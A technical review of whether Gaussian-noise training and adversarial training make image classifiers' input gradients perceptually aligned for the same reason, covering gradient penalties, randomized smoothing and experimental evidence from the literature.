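# Do Gaussian-noise training and adversarial training produce aligned gradients for the same reason?

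## What are aligned gradients, and how do the two training methods work?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as dog, frog or truck. The input gradient of a score is the rate at which that score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, calculated for every pixel and colour channel. It has the same shape as the picture, so it can be displayed as one. For a network with ordinary training, the gradient looks like television static. For a network trained to resist small disturbances of the image, it often shows edges, eyes or fur that a person recognises. Researchers call such gradients "perceptually aligned", or "aligned" for short.

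Two training methods are known to produce aligned gradients. Noise training adds random Gaussian noise to the training images. Adversarial training uses an algorithm to find small perturbations that make the model err, and adds those to the images instead. Only the adversarial perturbations depend on the model, so it is not obvious that the two methods should change the gradient in the same way, let alone for the same reason.

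### Computing the gradient

Write x for the image, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and z(c) for the score of class c. A final step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities:

p(c) = exp z(c) / Σₖ exp z(k)

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss L = −log p(y), where y is the correct label. It applies the chain rule backwards through the network to find how each weight affects the loss. Continuing this calculation to the pixels gives the input gradient in a single backward pass. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used input gradients to draw "saliency maps" in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They justified this with a linear approximation. Very close to the image x, the class score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels, and the gradient entries are the weights.

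One can differentiate a class score or the loss, and the results differ. The loss gradient is

∇L = Σₖ p(k) ∇z(k) − ∇z(y)

which is the average of all the class-score gradients, weighted by probability, minus the gradient for the correct class. It contrasts the correct class with its rivals, while a score gradient concerns one class alone. The difference shows up in practice. Simonyan and colleagues searched for images that maximise a class and got poor pictures when they maximised the probability, which can rise simply because other classes' scores fall.

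High accuracy does little to constrain a classifier's gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy, and *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites this result as a reason to prefer robust classifiers. For example, adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves the predictions unchanged, because the softmax cancels the addition, but it shifts each score's gradient by ∇g(x), which can be any image. This change does not affect the loss gradient, because the probabilities sum to one. But ordinary training constrains the loss only at the training images and leaves its slope there largely free. Something other than accuracy must therefore explain aligned gradients.

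### Three observations under one name

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, noticed that researchers had been using the one term for several different observations.

In the simplest sense, the gradient at a single image is aligned if it highlights the pixels that matter to a person, such as the outline of a bird, rather than the background.

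Another test is to follow the gradient. One starts from an image, moves it slightly in the direction that raises the score of a target class, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats this dozens or hundreds of times. With a robust model, an object of the target class gradually appears. This test is more demanding than highlighting because most of the gradients along the way are computed at images unlike anything in the training set.

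In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) averaged the gradients of noisy copies of one image. With about 50 copies and noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, the average looked much sharper than a single gradient. They conjectured that the raw derivatives fluctuate over tiny distances. When they followed one pixel's derivatives along a line between two images that no person could tell apart, the values swung widely. SmoothGrad needs no special training, so a sharp average is weak evidence about what a training method did to the network.

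People have mostly judged gradient alignment by eye. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) pointed out that countless directions could sensibly make an image look more like a given class, and they relied on visual inspection. Srinivas and colleagues instead scored a classifier's gradients by their perceptual similarity to those of a generative model, a network trained to produce images.

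### How large is a perturbation?

Both training methods change the image, so comparing them requires a way to measure the size of the change. Suppose the three pixels of a tiny image change by (0.2, −0.1, 0.2). The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.3. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, 0.2. If all three pixels change by 0.2 instead, the L-infinity norm stays at 0.2 but the L2 norm rises to about 0.35.

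An L-infinity budget therefore allows every pixel to move by the full amount at once, whereas an L2 budget limits their combined change, so a large change to one pixel leaves less for the rest. The difference between the two norms grows with resolution. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and changing each of them by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 3.9.

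### Noise training

Noise training looks for network weights θ that minimise the expected loss over both the data and the noise:

minimise over θ: E over (x, y) of E over η of L(x + η, y; θ), with η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise η has an independent Gaussian value for every pixel, with standard deviation σ, the noise level. Each time an image comes up in training, the program adds fresh noise to it, keeps the label, and updates the weights on the noisy image. The noise is equally likely to point in any direction in pixel space and does not depend on the network, and the procedure never computes an input gradient.

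### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the average over noise with a maximum over all perturbations δ within a budget ε:

minimise over θ: E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this form standard. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent, which despite its name climbs the loss here:

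1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Take a step of size α that raises the loss. Under an L-infinity budget, every pixel moves by α up or down, according to the sign of its derivative. Under an L2 budget, the whole image moves along the gradient by a length of α.
4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, project it back to the nearest allowed point. For L-infinity this means clipping each pixel's change to ε; for L2 it means shrinking the whole change to length ε.
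5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the weights on the final image with its original label.

Suppose the gradient for the three-pixel picture is (2, −1, 2) and α is 0.03. The L-infinity step is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03) and the L2 step is (0.02, −0.01, 0.02). If the loss were exactly linear, the L-infinity step would raise it by 0.15, which is α times the sum of the absolute gradient entries (their L1 norm, 5). The L2 step would raise it by 0.09, which is α times the gradient's Euclidean length, 3. The norm used to measure the gradient is called the dual of the norm that limits the step, so L1 is the dual of L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual.

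On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale (a budget of about 0.03 on the 0–1 scale). With seven steps, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. They also restarted the search from 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that the method gets close to the worst case that gradient-based search can reach. Networks trained on one-step perturbations with a large budget adapted to the narrow set of images that one step produces and gained no resistance to the multi-step attack.

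Adversarial training uses the input gradient to build every perturbation. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* gives this as the reason why a robust classifier's gradients resist arbitrary manipulation. The argument holds only for the loss gradient. Adding the same function of the input to every class score changes the score gradients but not the adversarial loss, so adversarial training does no more than ordinary training to prevent strange score gradients.

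### Randomized smoothing

It is easy to confuse noise training with randomized smoothing, which uses noise at prediction time. A smoothed classifier takes an existing network f and averages its output over noisy copies of the input:

f̂(x) = E over η of f(x + η), with η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used a version that takes a vote: it returns the class that f outputs most often. They proved that if the winning class has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up p₂, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

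R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. In practice a program estimates the probabilities from many random samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

The theorem holds however f was trained, but a network not trained on noisy images tends to misclassify them, which makes the vote useless. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on images with the same level of noise. Their method uses noise both to train the weights and to average the outputs. With noise training alone, the network runs once on the clean image and has no guarantee.

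A smoothed class score is an average over noisy copies of the input, so its gradient is the average of the gradients at those copies, which is the quantity SmoothGrad estimates. A smoothed network's clean-looking gradients could therefore come from the training, the averaging or both.

### The first sightings

The noise result came first. In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues briefly reported that adding noise during training also sharpened gradient maps, both in a classifier of handwritten digits and in a large photograph classifier. Combining noise training with averaging gave the cleanest maps. Later that year, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised the size of the input gradient directly and found that the gradients became easier to interpret.

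Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) drew attention to aligned gradients in adversarially trained networks with *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using budgets in both norms. They then plotted the loss gradients after only scaling and clipping them. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features, while the standard networks' gradients looked like noise. They also changed images by following the gradient far beyond the training budget, to an L2 distance of 40 on the reduced ImageNet, compared with a budget of 1 in training. The robust networks' images often looked like members of another class, while the standard networks' images looked like grainy copies of the original.

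Tsipras and colleagues suggested that because people ignore small perturbations, a network that learns to ignore them must rely on features closer to those people use. They described these experiments as exploratory. People also ignore small amounts of random noise, so the suggestion would apply equally well to Gaussian-noise training, and it can't be used to determine whether the two methods produce aligned gradients for the same reason.

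A year later, *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) turned the painting effect into an image generator. It used an ImageNet classifier trained with an L2 budget of 3. Each image began as a blurry random seed that matched the average colours and layout of a class, and was then changed by 60 gradient steps towards that class. The resulting images were recognisable and scored 259 on the Inception Score, which is higher when a second network classifies images confidently. BigGAN, a leading generator of the time, scored 233. But the images were far from matching real photographs. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones, they scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. The paper plausibly attributes the difference between the two results to the images being in effect adversarial examples, which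 tend to fool other networks too, including the one that does the scoring.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) soon found the effect outside adversarial training, in smoothed networks, in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports it again among a range of face-recognition models, most clearly in the adversarially trained ones, whose gradients trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face.

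### What "the same mechanism" could mean

One meaning of "the same reason" is that both methods put the same penalty on the gradient. Each objective might amount to the ordinary loss plus a penalty on large input gradients, and one could then compare which norm each penalty uses and how heavily it is weighted. For adversarial training with an L-infinity budget, *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives a penalty on the gradient's L1 norm. The answer then depends on whether noise training penalizes the same thing.

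In a looser sense, the two methods work for the same reason if their trained models share a property that aligns the gradients, even if each method produces that property differently. Srinivas and colleagues propose off-manifold robustness, which means that a model is less sensitive to changes that leave the set of natural images than to changes within it. Testing such a claim requires measuring trained models to see whether alignment rises and falls with the property under both methods.

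The remaining possibility is that both methods push the network towards the same target function, the one it would reach with unlimited data and capacity. For noise training, that function is known exactly. It gives the probability of each class given the noisy image, so the blurred data distribution (the distribution of images after noise is added) determines its gradients. Adversarial training has no such fixed distribution, because the perturbations change whenever the network does, but the two target functions might still have similar gradients.

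Answering the question in one sense does not answer it in the others. Two methods could penalize the gradient in different norms and still produce models that ignore the same directions. They could also apply nearly the same penalty for small disturbances but different penalties for large ones.

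## Does noise training give aligned gradients as adversarial training does?

Looking for a shared reason makes sense only if both methods produce aligned gradients. They probably do, but the evidence is less direct for noise training than for adversarial training. Later papers usually cite the 2019 study by Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, which used noise both to train the network and to compute every gradient, so either use could have produced the aligned gradients.

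### Painting with a smoothed classifier

Kaur and colleagues started from a ResNet-50, a common image network, that Cohen and colleagues had trained on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5. Its training involved no adversarial perturbations. They then tried to turn photographs into members of other classes by following the gradient, and did the same with a standard network and an adversarially trained one. For the noise-trained network, each step went as follows:

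1. Make 20 copies of the current image and add fresh noise to each, again with σ = 0.5.
2. Compute the gradient of the target class's score at each noisy copy.
3. Average the 20 gradients.
4. Move the image an L2 distance of 0.7 in the direction that raises the score.
5. If the image is now more than 40 away from the original photograph, pull it back to that distance.

After 300 steps, the standard network produced a grainy version of the original photograph. The smoothed network and the adversarially trained network both produced images that resembled the target class. In a 224-by-224-pixel picture, an L2 distance of 40 means that each value typically changes by about a tenth of the pixel range.

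Every step has the same length regardless of the gradient's size, so only the gradient's direction affects the final image. A training method that shrank the gradient without changing its direction would produce the same grainy images as before.

Kaur and colleagues also compared maximizing the target class's score before the softmax, averaged over the noisy copies, with maximizing the logarithm of its average probability. The images looked better with the score, so they used it for most of their figures. This choice slightly weakens the link with robustness, because the certificate for smoothed classifiers covers averaged probabilities or votes, but not averaged scores, which can be arbitrarily large. The function used to generate those images is therefore closely related to the certified classifier but not identical to it.

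### More noise gives larger features

Kaur and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks at noise levels of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. At the lowest level, features of the target class appeared scattered over the image. At the highest, they tended to form a single object. But accuracy fell as the noise increased. Cohen and colleagues measured 67, 57 and 44 per cent on clean ImageNet photographs for smoothed classifiers at these three levels.

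A simple calculation suggests why the features grow. Suppose that a pattern changes n pixel values by an amount a each. A detector that adds up those values gets a signal of na, while the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√n. The ratio is

signal / noise = a√n / σ

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 divides this ratio by four. To stay equally detectable at the same contrast, the pattern must cover 16 times as many pixels, so it must be four times as wide and four times as tall. As noise increases, it hides an eye or a patch of fur before the outline of a whole dog, so a classifier that works in heavy noise has to use the larger pattern.

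This explanation fits the images, but the experiment can't show whether the training noise or the averaging noise was responsible, because each network was smoothed at the noise level used to train it. The standard network had no noise at either stage (σ = 0).

### Adding adversarial training makes little visible difference

One of the study's comparisons bears directly on whether noise training and adversarial training have the same effect. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) had combined the two methods in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. For each training image, their algorithm draws between one and eight noise samples and searches for a small perturbation that most reduces the probability of the correct class, averaged over those samples. It then adds the same noise samples to the perturbed image and trains the network on the results.

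The combination made smoothed classifiers considerably more robust. On ImageNet, the share of images with a correct and certified prediction rose from 49 to 56 per cent at an L2 radius of 0.5, and from 19 to 28 per cent at a radius of 2. Adversarially training the underlying network without noise gave noticeably worse certified accuracy. Evidently, a network that resists adversarial perturbations does not necessarily classify images well in heavy noise.

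Kaur and colleagues generated images with both kinds of network, at σ = 0.5 and 1.0, and saw no large difference in quality. They used the noise-only networks for the rest of the paper to show that aligned gradients can arise without adversarial training.

If alignment simply increased with robustness, the more robust networks should have produced better images. They may have done so by a margin too small to notice, since nobody scored the images. Noise training may also have already produced most of the available improvement, which would suggest that the two methods overlap. But the averaging could equally have hidden a real difference between the networks.

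### What averaging does on its own

SmoothGrad averages an ordinary network's gradients over noisy copies of an image, which shows how much averaging can change a gradient map when training stays the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods for explaining predictions, reports that a larger noise level σ makes the map steadier but less specific to the image.

Averaging steadies the gradient because of an identity known as Stein's lemma, which Salman and colleagues used to build an attack that needs no derivatives. For any output f of the network and Gaussian noise η of level σ,

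E[∇f(x + η)] = (1/σ²) E[η f(x + η)]

The right-hand side contains only the network's outputs. A network's gradient can vary sharply between nearby points, but if its outputs hardly change, these variations cancel in the average. When f is a probability, between 0 and 1, the averaged gradient's length is at most about 0.4/σ, or 0.8 at σ = 0.5, even if the network's weights are random.

Averaging therefore guarantees that the gradient is limited in size, but not that it is meaningful. The average depends only on what the network computes on noisy images, and a network trained on clean images may compute little of use on noisy ones. SmoothGrad gave its best maps with noise of at most 20 per cent of the pixel range, whereas the main painting experiment used 50 per cent.

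More recent evidence suggests that training on noise matters when the noise is heavy. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and gradually removing it. A classifier's gradient can steer this process towards a chosen class. Classifiers that had not been trained on the noise lost accuracy on the partly denoised images, and their gradients were too unstable to be informative. When the paper tried estimating the clean image first and classifying that, the gradients became much steadier, though still less steady than a robust classifier's.

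So averaging alone probably would not have let a standard network paint well at σ = 0.5. It is still unclear whether a noise-trained network has aligned gradients without averaging.

### A clean image is unusual input for a noise-trained network

The evidence on adversarial training is simple to interpret because Tsipras and colleagues plotted a single gradient computed on a clean image. The painting experiment with the smoothed network included no such plot, and the network processed only noisy copies, even at the first step.

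The difference matters because of how Gaussian noise behaves in high dimensions. The squared length of the noise is a sum of d independent terms, each with mean σ². When d is large, the random variation in the terms nearly cancels, and the length is almost always close to

‖η‖₂ ≈ σ√d

with a standard deviation of only about σ/√2. For a 224 by 224 colour image and σ = 0.5, the length is about 194, give or take 0.35. The most likely value of the noise in any single pixel is zero, yet a training image within a distance of 190 of its clean original would be an 11-standard-deviation event. The training images surround the clean photograph in a thin shell and leave the middle empty.

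Cohen and colleagues used this fact to explain why a network trained on clean images may fail on noisy ones. At moderately high noise levels, the two sets of images hardly overlap. Conversely, noise training controls the network's average loss on the shell, which doesn't include the clean image at the centre. Adversarial training with an L2 budget of 3 instead keeps every training image within a distance of 3 from a clean one.

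The gradient at a clean image could still be good. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so if noise training improves it on the shell, it also improves it at the clean image in the centre. A deep network could behave similarly if its early layers filter out the noise and pass on the remaining features. Or its gradient could change considerably between the shell and the centre. The only way to find out is to compute and inspect gradients at clean images.

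### The one-sample result

Kaur and colleagues varied the number of noisy copies averaged per step, using 1, 5, 20, 25, 50 or 75. Using more than 20 made little difference. With a single copy, the images were somewhat less developed (for example, a terrier had fewer ears), but they still resembled the target class.

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) took this as evidence that the training is mainly responsible. They argued that with one copy there is no averaging within a step, and that a standard network would certainly not give aligned gradients under the same conditions. They reported no experiment on the standard network, but the later work on diffusion guidance makes their assumption plausible.

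The argument leaves out the averaging across steps. The figure shows finished images, each made by adding up 300 small steps with fresh noise at every step. Suppose that each step has length 0.7, and only a tenth of that length points towards the target class while the rest is random static. The useful parts all point the same way, so they add up to 0.07 × 300 = 21. The static points in a new direction each time, so it grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to about 0.7 × √300 ≈ 12. The finished change would then point mostly towards the target class, even though any single gradient would look like static to a person.

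Real gradients won't match this example exactly, because the image changes at each step and the static may not be fully independent between steps. But the example shows that 300 steps can produce a recognisable picture even if the gradients at every step are unrecognisable. With 20 copies per step, each picture combines 6,000 noisy gradients.

The one-sample result shows that a large average within each step is not essential. Attributing the pictures to training would also require running the standard network with the same noise and number of copies for the same 300 steps. Even a successful run would only test gradients at noisy images, not the noise-trained network's gradient at a clean image.

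### Gradients without averaging

Before the painting experiment, Smilkov and colleagues had already tested the two uses of noise separately in the SmoothGrad paper. They trained models with and without noise, and computed gradients for each with and without noise. They reported that noise training gave sharper maps even when no noise was added in computing the gradient. This case isolates the effect of training, because the map is a single gradient at a clean image.

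This is direct but limited evidence that noise training changes the plain gradient. It consists of example maps judged by eye, in a short section of a paper about something else. The maps also test only highlighting, not painting.

Srinivas and colleagues provide a second piece of evidence. They scored the input gradients of CIFAR-10 networks trained at many noise levels and found the best alignment at intermediate levels. They call these networks "randomized smoothing" models, but the training objective they give is plain noise training. They describe no averaging at prediction time, so it is hard to attribute the alignment to averaging alone.

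*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compared the plain gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on small pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Ordinary networks gave noisy, diffuse saliency maps, and adversarially trained ones gave sharper maps that were sometimes brittle. Adding a Gaussian filter inside the network during adversarial training made the saliency maps more coherent. This filter blurs the network's internal feature maps and adds no noise. The comparison did not include a noise-trained network, so it doesn't show whether noise training would have given equally sharp maps.

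A less direct result hints that the two methods favour different features. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trained a classifier on lightly noised images, then used its internal representations as a target for a second classifier during adversarial training. The second classifier became less robust, and its input gradients became more sensitive to medium and fine detail. When the target came instead from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise, the input gradients shrank, mostly in the coarse patterns where they had been largest.

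If noise training and adversarial training led to the same features, one would expect the first classifier to be a helpful guide for the second, but it was a harmful one. However, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* measured the gradients of the second classifier, not those of the noise-trained one. It also used little noise, which leaves fine detail visible and does less to make the network ignore it. The result may therefore not hold at the noise levels where Kaur and colleagues produced whole objects.

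## What does each method penalise in the gradient?

When the perturbations are small, each training objective is approximately the ordinary loss plus a penalty that depends on the loss's derivatives at the clean image, although neither objective explicitly contains the gradient's size. If the two penalties were the same, the methods would share a mechanism in the strictest sense.

### The noise penalty

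For a small perturbation δ, a Taylor expansion gives

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δᵀ∇L + ½ δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Now let δ be Gaussian noise and take the average. The middle term averages to zero, because the noise is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one. In the last term, noise in different pixels is independent, so only the diagonal entries of H contribute, each multiplied by σ². As *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) derives for an arbitrary loss,

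E[L(x + η)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) tr H

where the trace, tr H, is the sum of the diagonal entries.

This is a penalty on curvature, and the gradient has dropped out. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed how it comes back. For the loss L = −log p(y), the Hessian splits into two parts:

H = ∇log p(y) ∇log p(y)ᵀ − ∇²p(y) / p(y)

The trace of the first part is the squared L2 length of the gradient. The second part can have either sign. Some images are ambiguous, so suppose that the label varies and that the network predicts the true probability of each class. Averaging over labels multiplies the second part by p(k) for each class k, which cancels the denominator. What remains is the second derivative of Σₖ p(k), and that sum is always 1, so the second part vanishes. The noise penalty is then

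(σ²/2) Σₖ p(k) ‖∇log p(k)‖²

which is the average squared L2 norm of the gradients of the log class probabilities.

Bishop derived this for squared error and for cross-entropy with separate yes-or-no outputs, and the same steps work for softmax. His result holds at the minimum of the objective, where the network's outputs differ from the true probabilities only by an amount of order σ². Elsewhere the two penalties differ. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* (An, 1996) describes the input-noise penalty as related to the usual regularizers but distinct from them.

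The condition requires the probabilities to be right for each image, not just on average, and a large network that has memorised its training labels will not satisfy it. The same formula for the Hessian, Σₖ p(k) ∇log p(k) ∇log p(k)ᵀ, also holds for any label if the class scores are linear in the pixels around x. Networks built from ReLUs (units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise) are linear in this way within small regions, but noise carries the image across the borders between regions, where the slope of the scores changes abruptly.

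So it may not be safe to drop the second part in a modern network. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) examined noise added to the weights instead of the pixels. Penalizing the trace without the corresponding part improved generalization more than penalizing the full trace, and the paper concludes that Bishop's simplification does not carry over to weight noise. The same caution seems sensible for pixel noise.

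### The adversarial penalty

Under adversarial training the linear term survives, because the attack chooses δ to make it as large as possible. Within a budget ε, the largest possible value of δᵀ∇L is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, so

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε ‖∇L‖*

To first order, adversarial training with an L2 budget penalises the gradient's L2 norm. With an L-infinity budget, it penalises the L1 norm, which favours sparse gradients. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) found a one-to-one empirical relationship between average gradient norms and vulnerability to attack, so this first-order term accounts for a good part of the vulnerability that adversarial training has to reduce. The paper also proved that in common networks with untrained weights, the L1 norm grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

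Even with an L2 budget, the adversarial penalty differs from the noise penalty because it uses the loss gradient for the given label instead of an average over classes, and it doesn't square the norm. Reducing a gradient's length from 10 to 9 lowers the unsquared norm by 1 and the squared norm by 19, while reducing it from 1 to 0 lowers both by 1. The same reduction in length therefore lowers the noise penalty much more for images with steep gradients than for images with shallow ones, but lowers the adversarial penalty equally for both.

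### Average direction against worst direction

A variant of adversarial training called TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, allows a closer comparison. It minimises the loss on the clean image plus a weight β times the largest change in the predicted probabilities that any perturbation within the budget can cause. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, expanded it for small perturbations:

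KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = Σₖ p(k) ∇log p(k) ∇log p(k)ᵀ

The eigenvalues of F, the Fisher information matrix, measure how fast the predicted probabilities change along a set of perpendicular directions in pixel space. With an L2 budget, the worst perturbation lies along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, and the penalty (for β = 1) is (ε²/2) λmax(F). Averaging over Gaussian noise instead gives (σ²/2) tr F, which depends on the sum of all the eigenvalues and equals the noise penalty above.

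In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) had already compared their method, which penalises the largest eigenvalue, with a version that uses random perturbations and penalises the sum of the eigenvalues. They argued that if a model is much more sensitive in one direction than in others, it makes little sense to smooth it equally in all directions.

This objection does not apply with two classes, because only one direction changes the predicted probabilities to first order. That direction is w, the gradient of the difference between the two scores. The Fisher matrix is then p(1 − p) wwᵀ, which has a single non-zero eigenvalue, so its trace and its largest eigenvalue are equal. Most of a random perturbation is perpendicular to w and has no first-order effect. The component along w has standard deviation σ regardless of the number of pixels, so at this order noise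 of level σ has the same effect as an L2 budget of ε = σ.

With K classes, F has at most K − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, so the trace can be up to K − 1 times the largest one. The ratio depends on the image. For example, if three classes have perpendicular score gradients of equal length and are equally likely, the trace is twice the largest eigenvalue. If their probabilities are instead 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the largest eigenvalue makes up about 97 per cent of the trace. So when only two classes have substantial probability on an image, penalising the average direction is nearly the same as penalising the worst one, even in a classifier with a thousand classes.

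### A case that needs no approximation

For a linear classifier with the exponential loss, one can calculate both objectives exactly. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the loss exp(−y wᵀx), so that w is the score's gradient everywhere. Gaussian noise adds a Gaussian term with variance σ²‖w‖² to the exponent. Its average effect is to multiply the loss by

exp(σ²‖w‖² / 2)

Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, used this kind of calculation to train on infinitely many noisy copies of each example without generating any. An L2 adversary shifts the exponent by ε‖w‖ and multiplies the loss by

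exp(ε‖w‖)

Both factors depend only on the length of w. Taking logarithms turns the noise factor into a penalty on the squared length and the adversarial factor into a penalty on the length. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the best w under noise is also the best w under an L2 budget of ε = σ²‖w‖. Since both problems are convex, adversarial training with this budget gives the same classifier as noise training, with the same gradient, at any noise level.

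This example also shows how a penalty on a gradient's size can change its direction. Suppose that yx, the image multiplied by its label, has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The best weights under noise are then

w = (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ μ

For example, an image might contain a coarse pattern with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, and a fine pattern with mean 0.02 and variance 0.0004. Without noise, their weights are 0.5/0.25 = 2 and 0.02/0.0004 = 50, so the barely visible fine pattern dominates the gradient. Noise with σ = 0.5 adds 0.25 to each variance, which changes the weights to 1 and 0.08, so the coarse pattern dominates instead. An L2 adversary with a budget of about 0.25 produces the same weights. As the noise grows, w turns towards μ, which looks like image content because it is half the difference between the two average class images. Helland and VanHoudnos cite a similar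 result by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that adversarial training also turns a linear classifier's gradient towards the difference between the class means.

Every noise level has a matching budget, but some budgets have no matching noise level. If a linear classifier can separate a finite training set by a margin wider than the budget ε, adversarial training can keep reducing the loss by making w longer. Gaussian noise occasionally pushes a point across the boundary however wide the margin is, so training with it always limits the length of w.

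### Where the approximations fail

Deep networks are far from this linear case, and the noise levels and budgets used in practice are not small. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) gives a way to judge what counts as small. With two classes and linear scores, the approximation ½ δᵀFδ gives the same harm for a step towards the decision boundary as for a step away from it, but the true harms differ by an amount proportional to ε³‖w‖³. The approximation is therefore good only when the perturbation changes the score difference by much less than 1.

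The first-order formula greatly underestimates the loss from a perturbation that flips a confident prediction. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the score difference is about 4.6 and the loss is 0.01. Moving the image to the decision boundary raises the loss to 0.69, but the formula predicts less than 0.06. The gradient at the clean image is small because the network is confident there, so it is a poor guide to the slope nearer the boundary.

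Noise training has its own version of the problem. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) writes out the full expansion, which contains every even-order derivative of the loss and is often intractable. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, took another approach. They observed that averaging over Gaussian noise smooths the loss in the same way that heat spreads through a material, and that the Taylor approximation is only as good as the network is smooth overall. The heat equation leads to an exact formula for a smooth loss:

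E[L(x + η)] = L(x) + ½ ∫ E[tr H(x + √s ξ)] ds, with s running from 0 to σ² and ξ ~ N(0, I)

Noise training thus penalises the curvature at all noise levels up to σ, with half the weight on levels above 0.7σ. At σ = 0.5, most of the penalty applies to very noisy images. The small-noise formula describes the gradient at the clean image, which the actual objective barely penalises.

### Training on the penalty directly

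If a gradient penalty explains the alignment, a network trained with that penalty and no perturbations should have aligned gradients too. Ross and Doshi-Velez reported such an effect in 2017. Helland and VanHoudnos tested the idea more systematically on CIFAR-10 in 2021, training the same ResNet-18 architecture in eight ways:

- They trained one network normally, and another by defensive distillation, which copies the softened predictions of an ordinary network.
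- Two had explicit penalties, on the L1 norm of the loss gradient and on the trace of the Fisher matrix.
- Three had adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, using one-step attacks, seven-step attacks or TRADES with β = 6.
- The last had TRADES with β = 10,000, so that smoothness outweighed accuracy.

The images painted from each network started as random noise and took 2,048 gradient steps towards a chosen class. The ordinary network's images were mostly unrecognisable. The distilled network's were clearly more recognisable, but a viewer who did not know the target class could still rarely identify it. The network with the L1 penalty produced cars with tyres, deer with something like antlers, and ships with masts. The network with the Fisher penalty produced scattered versions of the same features. One-step and seven-step adversarial training gave the most recognisable objects.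 TRADES with β = 6 gave the most robust network, but its images were less recognisable than those from one-step or seven-step training.

The over-penalised network labelled every image a ship, and its images had no recognisable content. Helland and VanHoudnos concluded that smoothness must be combined with a well-oriented decision boundary, which comes from minimising the ordinary loss. In the linear example, μ supplies the orientation and σ² the smoothing. But the collapsed network is weak evidence for the theory, because a classifier that gives the same answer to everything has almost no gradient, and any account of aligned gradients would predict that it fails. The distilled network is a better test, since it was smoothed and still classified well, although distillation is also known to leave networks vulnerable to attack.

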